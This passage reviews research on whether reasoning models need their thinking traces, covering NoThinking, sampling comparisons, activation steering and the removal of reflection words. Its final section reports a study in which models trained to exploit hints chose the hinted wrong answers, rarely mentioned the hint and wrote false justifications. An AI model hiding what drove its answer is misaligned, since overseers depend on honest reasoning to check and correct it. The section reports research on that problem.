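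Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the main model in the NoThinking experiment. All three needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and voting over shorter chains hardly helped. Truncation again explains part of this, because the models spent many of those tokens describing their approach before they began to search, and a model that went straight to the search might need fewer. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once the chains were long enough, adding parallel samples improved accuracy with less compute than lengthening the chains further.

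A test with simpler steps supports the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then gave them words from it and had them keep a running total of the values. The task requires only accurate execution, without planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six values at once, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100.

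Sinha and colleagues then tested whether voting over direct answers could match chain of thought. They sampled enough direct answers from Gemma3-12B, an ordinary language model, to use as many tokens as its chain of thought. The majority vote was only marginally better than a single answer and stayed far below chain of thought. This is evidence against voting over bare answers, but it doesn't apply directly to NoThinking, whose responses usually contain some working, as in the 373-token solution to the logarithm problem.

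A transformer could in theory learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one step at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of direct answers with chain of thought on products of two-by-two matrices, a task believed to be inherently sequential. They did not repeat the voting test. Without a chain of thought, none of the models could reliably multiply even two matrices.

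### Parallel sampling with full traces

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on competition mathematics when both used the same number of solutions. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the AIME 2025 problems. In the parallel condition, a majority vote chose among independent solutions. In the sequential condition, the model saw one or more of its earlier solutions and answered again, for up to eight rounds.

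Every sample in this experiment contained a full thinking trace with no token limit, so the result doesn't show that short answers can replace a long trace. It also doesn't contradict the graph experiments, because sequential computation there means a longer single chain, while here it means starting a new trace after reading an old solution.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The best-supported one is that models explore less after seeing an earlier answer. Successive solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did, and in one case Qwen3-14B repeated the same faulty argument and the same answer, 147, when the correct answer was 735. Neither voting nor the longer input was the main explanation. Applying the same vote to the sequential answers didn't close the gap, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 62–63% when the researchers put up to 32,000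 tokens of irrelevant code before programming problems.

The models also wrote shorter reasoning traces in later rounds. On programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces fell to an average of under 2,000 tokens when it was given all its earlier solutions. Gu and colleagues equalised the number of solutions but not the number of tokens, so the parallel condition used more reasoning, which may explain part of its lead.

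### Difficulty and kind of task

Extra samples, like extra thinking, are wasted on many problems, either because one sample is enough or because the problem is too hard for any number to help. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, compared the number of samples that gives the best accuracy over a whole benchmark with the smallest number that gives the best accuracy on each problem. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 with majority voting, the per-problem number averaged only 6% of the benchmark-wide number.

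*AdaptThink* provides similar evidence from a comparison of both modes on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a cap of about 16,000 tokens, enough for most traces to finish. On MATH-500, NoThinking was about as accurate as Thinking on the three easiest of the five levels, and slightly more accurate on the easiest. Across benchmarks, the benefit of the trace rose steeply with difficulty. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model skipped the trace after reinforcement learning had taught it to choose between modes.

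| Benchmark | Thinking (%) | NoThinking (%) | Trace skipped after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.1 | 99.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 24.2 | 6.3 |

The training rewarded correct answers and added a small bonus for skipping the trace, so the last column partly reflects the bonus. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the bonus still skipped the trace on 70.4% of GSM8K problems and 0.2% of AIME problems. The trained 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate than constant thinking on all three benchmarks.

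These results complicate the low-budget findings. Hard problems gain the most from a trace, but their traces are also the longest, so a tight budget is most likely to cut them off before they finish.

Whether a reasoning trace helps depends on more than the difficulty of the problem. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar report experiments on a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Traces helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps each, but hurt when the problems were alike and each required many steps. In the second case, models that answered directly did better by as much as 50 percentage points. Tong and Çakar suggest that traces help a model generalise across different problems, but that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the graph experiments, in which longer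 problems required longer chains. At the least, it means that writing out the steps doesn't always help when a problem has many of them.

*S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) extends the comparison to images, video and sound. The researchers ran 13 open multimodal models with thinking off and on. With thinking off, a model wrote nothing, and the researchers read its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options. With thinking on, it wrote a trace of up to 2,048 tokens. To test smaller budgets, they cut the same trace short, closed the thinking block and read the probabilities again.

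They tested four of the models at several thinking budgets. A short trace could lower scores, as it had on GSM8K. With 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma lost more than 13 percentage points on both images and video. Larger budgets helped, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 64.8% on the image tasks with thinking off to more than 69.7% with about 400 tokens of thinking per question. However, thinking usually made the models' probabilities less reliable. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities, got worse for 10 of the 13 models on images and 12 on video. Thinking also did little to help models predict physical events, such as whether two objects would touch. No model with thinking scored above 58% on these questions at any budget, where guessing gives 50%.

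The largest gains came in games, where each move changes the situation the model faces next. Thinking raised Qwen3.8-27B's progress from 8.1% to 28.0% on BALROG, a collection of mostly text and dungeon games, and from 34.6% to 49.3% on the browser games of GameWorld. The model generated an average of 1,636 thinking tokens per move, and the games paused while it did.

On some tasks, however, further training can give a model the gain it would otherwise get only from a long trace. Clef, which other developers made by further training Qwen3.8-27B to choose among options directly, reached 33.3% on BALROG without writing anything. On GameWorld, the best model of this kind reached 40.9%, well below the score with thinking.

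## Whether models still reason when the thinking block is empty

A NoThinking answer skips the thinking trace but still contains reasoning. For the logarithm problem, the model wrote 373 tokens of working after the closed thinking block, so it didn't need the block to reach 25. This doesn't show that it could have reached 25 without writing any working, and the tests of bare answers by Sinha and colleagues count against that claim.

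People also argue that a trace is not a true report of how the model reached its answer. Even an inaccurate trace could be useful, because it could leave out something that influenced the answer and still contain calculations that the answer depended on. NoThinking tests only whether the thinking block is necessary. Other experiments would have to test whether a model needs written reasoning at all and whether its traces are true reports.

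### Reasoning outside the thinking block

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, ran the NoThinking prompt on three other reasoning models. These are their results on AIME 2024, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Normal length (tokens) | NoThinking accuracy (%) | NoThinking length (tokens) |
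|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.33 | 14,142 | 46.67 | 7,980 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.00 | 15,161 | 34.67 | 6,200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.33 | 12,720 | 25.33 | 2,511 |

QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus have no built-in no-think mode, and they went on reasoning for thousands of tokens after the empty thinking block. Qwen3-32B, which does have one, wrote much less and lost the most accuracy. Part of the losses may come from NoThinking's lower token cap, which was 10,000 compared with 32,768 for normal output. Many of QwQ-32B's answers probably hit the lower cap, since they averaged 7,980 tokens.

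Hybrid models have both a think mode and a no-think mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined what such models write when thinking is off. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.33% with an average of 11,395 tokens in think mode, and 24.00% with 4,062 tokens in no-think mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 6.67% with 1,729 tokens. It belongs to an older series, so some of Qwen3-8B's lead in no-think mode could come from better general training.

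Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 12,184 times in Qwen3-8B's think-mode answers and 184 times in its no-think answers. Even per token, they were about 24 times rarer in no-think mode, so the no-think answers were not just thinking traces moved outside the block.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge the answers of three Qwen3 models. It found reasoning outside the empty thinking block in 92 to 100% of no-think answers. This is good evidence that the models still wrote out reasoning, but weaker evidence that they were still in think mode. The judge's category covered any chain of thought in the visible answer, which would probably include an ordinary worked solution, and the prompt in the paper's example asks the model to "reason step by step".

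### Pushing a model towards its think mode

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested whether a no-think answer draws on the same internal processes as a thinking trace. Text alone cannot show this, so they changed the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. They used three hybrid models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, on 120 competition mathematics problems.

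They first looked for the difference between the two modes. Each model answered every problem 16 times in each mode. Liu and Honavar averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each mode's answers and then over the problems, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{think}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no-think}}.$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the space of activations. They then ran each model in no-think mode and added a multiple of $v$ to the activations at every token it generated:

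$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this shifts the activations by the full average difference between the modes. The weights and the empty thinking block stay the same. The table shows the accuracy and average length at the best of five values of $\alpha$, which was 2 for the Qwen models and 1.5 for MiniCPM.

| Model | No-think mode | No-think mode with $v$ added | Think mode |
|---|---|---|---|
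| Qwen3-8B | 17.8%, 4,268 tokens | 45.1%, 14,587 tokens | 55.7%, 17,782 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0%, 4,069 tokens | 42.2%, 14,352 tokens | 54.4%, 17,552 tokens |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 18.0%, 10,268 tokens | 46.1%, 25,995 tokens | 58.4%, 31,430 tokens |

Adding $v$ closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes in all three models. It also made the models write out much more reasoning, and their answers were 2.5 to 3.5 times as long. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra text from that of the activations, so the gain is not evidence that the models had learned to reason silently.

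Liu and Honavar also trained the models in no-think mode, using reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on written traces, and a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They suspected that much of any improvement would be thinking leakage, meaning that reasoning behaviour from think mode appears in output meant to contain none. To test this, they measured how far training had moved the average no-think activations along $v$, as a fraction of the original gap:

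$$d = \frac{\langle \bar{h}'_{\text{no-think}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no-think}},\, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}'$ is the average after training. They then subtracted $d\,v$ at every generated token, which cancels that movement on average but leaves the trained weights in place.

For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score in no-think mode from 17.8% to 47.2%. Subtracting the movement along $v$ lowered the score to 34.9%, so 12.3 of the 29.4 points gained, or 42%, depended on that movement. Across nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards think mode, the share of the gain that depended on this movement ranged from 42% to 79%.

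Several controls make it unlikely that the intervention merely damaged the models:

- **A different direction.** Liu and Honavar built a second direction from the clean solutions that follow a thinking trace. Adding it to the original models roughly halved the length of their answers and slightly lowered their accuracy. A push towards the style of a finished solution is therefore not enough.
- **The same subtraction elsewhere.** Subtracting the movement along the second direction barely changed accuracy. For the Qwen models this is a weak test, because training had hardly moved them that way. For MiniCPM the movement was about half as large as along $v$, and removing it cost no accuracy.
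- **Training that went the wrong way.** Two trained versions of MiniCPM had become less accurate and had moved away from think mode. Cancelling their movement raised accuracy by 1.7 points in each case.
- **Repetitive answers.** The subtraction made some answers loop, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained among answers that ended normally.

The 42 to 79% figures are harder to interpret because pushing the original models away from think mode also lowered their accuracy. The drop was between a third and a half as large as the drop an equal push caused in the trained versions. Some of the accuracy the trained models lost may therefore be accuracy they had before training.

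The empty block itself helps keep a model out of think mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in three Qwen3 models in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Later tokens can use the block only through attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier tokens. When the researchers stopped all heads from attending to the block, the models' activations shifted fully to think mode. Blocking only the 5% of heads that attended most to it produced 66 to 88% of that shift, while blocking a random 5% had almost no effect. Because the text was fixed, the test shows a change in the models' internal state but does not show whether accuracy improved.

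These experiments used hybrid models, which had learned to treat an empty block as a signal for no-think mode. The main model in the original NoThinking experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had no such built-in mode. Its NoThinking answers may also have drawn on thinking behaviour, but this is an inference from other models. QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave long answers under the same prompt, which makes the inference plausible, but they are different models too.

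### What long traces contribute during training

Part of the benefit of long traces may come from training, where they teach a model skills that it can later use in shorter answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on 80,000 direct answers and the other on 80,000 examples that mixed thinking traces with direct answers. With thinking off, the first scored 53.1% on MATH-500 and the second 77.4%. But the second also wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, compared with 430, and used reflection words heavily. It seems to have learned long reasoning from the traces and then used it in both modes.

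Xu, Bai and colleagues found that training reasoning models with an empty thinking block can improve their performance in normal thinking mode (*Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). They took models already trained on long traces and trained them further by reinforcement learning, with an empty block at the start of every answer, then tested them with thinking turned back on. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 runs, with equal compute for both kinds of training.

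| Model | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Training with thinking removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.6 | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 75.7 | 79.9 |

Part of this advantage probably arises because shorter answers allow more training with the same amount of computing. Xu and colleagues also suggest that checking behavior carries over from one mode to the other. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of checking steps fell and then rose during training in both modes, which is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

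Zhu and colleagues found influence in the opposite direction, with no-think training drawing on the think mode. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning in no-think mode and tested it on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and average answer length rose from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. To test how much of the gain depended on the think mode, they identified eight directions in the activations that separate the two modes. As the trained model answered, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. The replacement removed 75% of the accuracy gain and shortened the answers from about 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing activations along eight random directions removed none of the gain.

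The reward depended only on the final answer, so it isn't obvious why training should favour thinking. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers resembled think-mode text slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. A single training step that rewarded the correct answers shifted the model towards think mode. The shift disappeared when they shuffled the rewards among the answers.

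These studies suggest that the two modes rely on much of the same learning, so training one affects the other. The studies differ on whether no-think training adds anything new. Zhu and colleagues amplified the weight changes from training, and the model reached at most 72% in no-think mode, just below the original model's 74% in think mode. They take this as a sign that training mainly reactivates existing abilities.

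That explanation doesn't fully fit the smallest model in the study by Xu and colleagues. Training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 with an empty thinking block from 12.4% to 37.5%, while its answers got slightly shorter on average, from 5,700 to 5,300 tokens. The new score was also higher than the 29.6% it had reached before training with a full thinking trace of up to three times that length. This model had previously learned only by imitating traces, so it may have had more to gain from reinforcement learning than Qwen3-8B did.

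### Removing the words of reflection

Another way to find out which parts of a trace matter is to remove some, as Wang, Feng and colleagues did with a method called NoWait. They listed words that often mark second thoughts in QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe", and made it almost impossible for a model to generate them. The model still wrote a thinking trace, but it had to continue without those words.

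The paper's headline figure is that traces became up to 27 to 51% shorter, depending on the model. The savings on mathematics were smaller, at 13 to 31%:

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Change in length | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.33 to 71.33 | −16% | 66.67 to 68.00 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.00 to 69.33 | −26% | 59.33 to 62.67 | −23% |
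| Qwen3-32B | 81.33 to 83.33 | −16% | 66.67 to 64.44 | −14% |

These accuracy changes are small enough to be due to chance. Shorter traces also had a scoring advantage, since any trace that reached the 32,768-token cap counted as wrong. On problems with images, accuracy fell more consistently. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 7.25 points on the EMMA-mini benchmark, where its answers became 60% shorter.

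NoWait shows that models can do without part of a typical trace, but it does not show that they can do without checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation without using any of the banned words. The traces also still exceeded 10,000 tokens on both AIME sets. The same models lost far more accuracy with the NoThinking prompt than with NoWait.

Changes to the model itself can have a similar effect. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3-4B separate parameters for thinking and no-think modes in part of each layer. Its no-think answers on AIME 2024 contained 17 times fewer reflection words than those of the same model fine-tuned in the usual way, and were less than half as long, at 4,101 tokens. Accuracy rose from 35.33% to 44.67%. Evidently, the no-think answers did not depend on leaked reflection for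 their accuracy, although 4,101 tokens still leave room for a lot of written reasoning.

### Traces that leave out what drove the answer

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's trace accurately reflects its reasoning. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, though these rates depend partly on what counts as a mention. Traces without a mention of the hint were longer on average than those with one, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

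In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

A chain of thought can help a model work out an answer even if it omits some of what influenced that answer. Anthropic notes that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that do require one. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than as an account of everything that influenced the model. In the graph-search task, for example, writing down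 each point helps a model find the next.

A trace can also state its steps explicitly and still include useless ones, like the numerical search in the logarithm problem.
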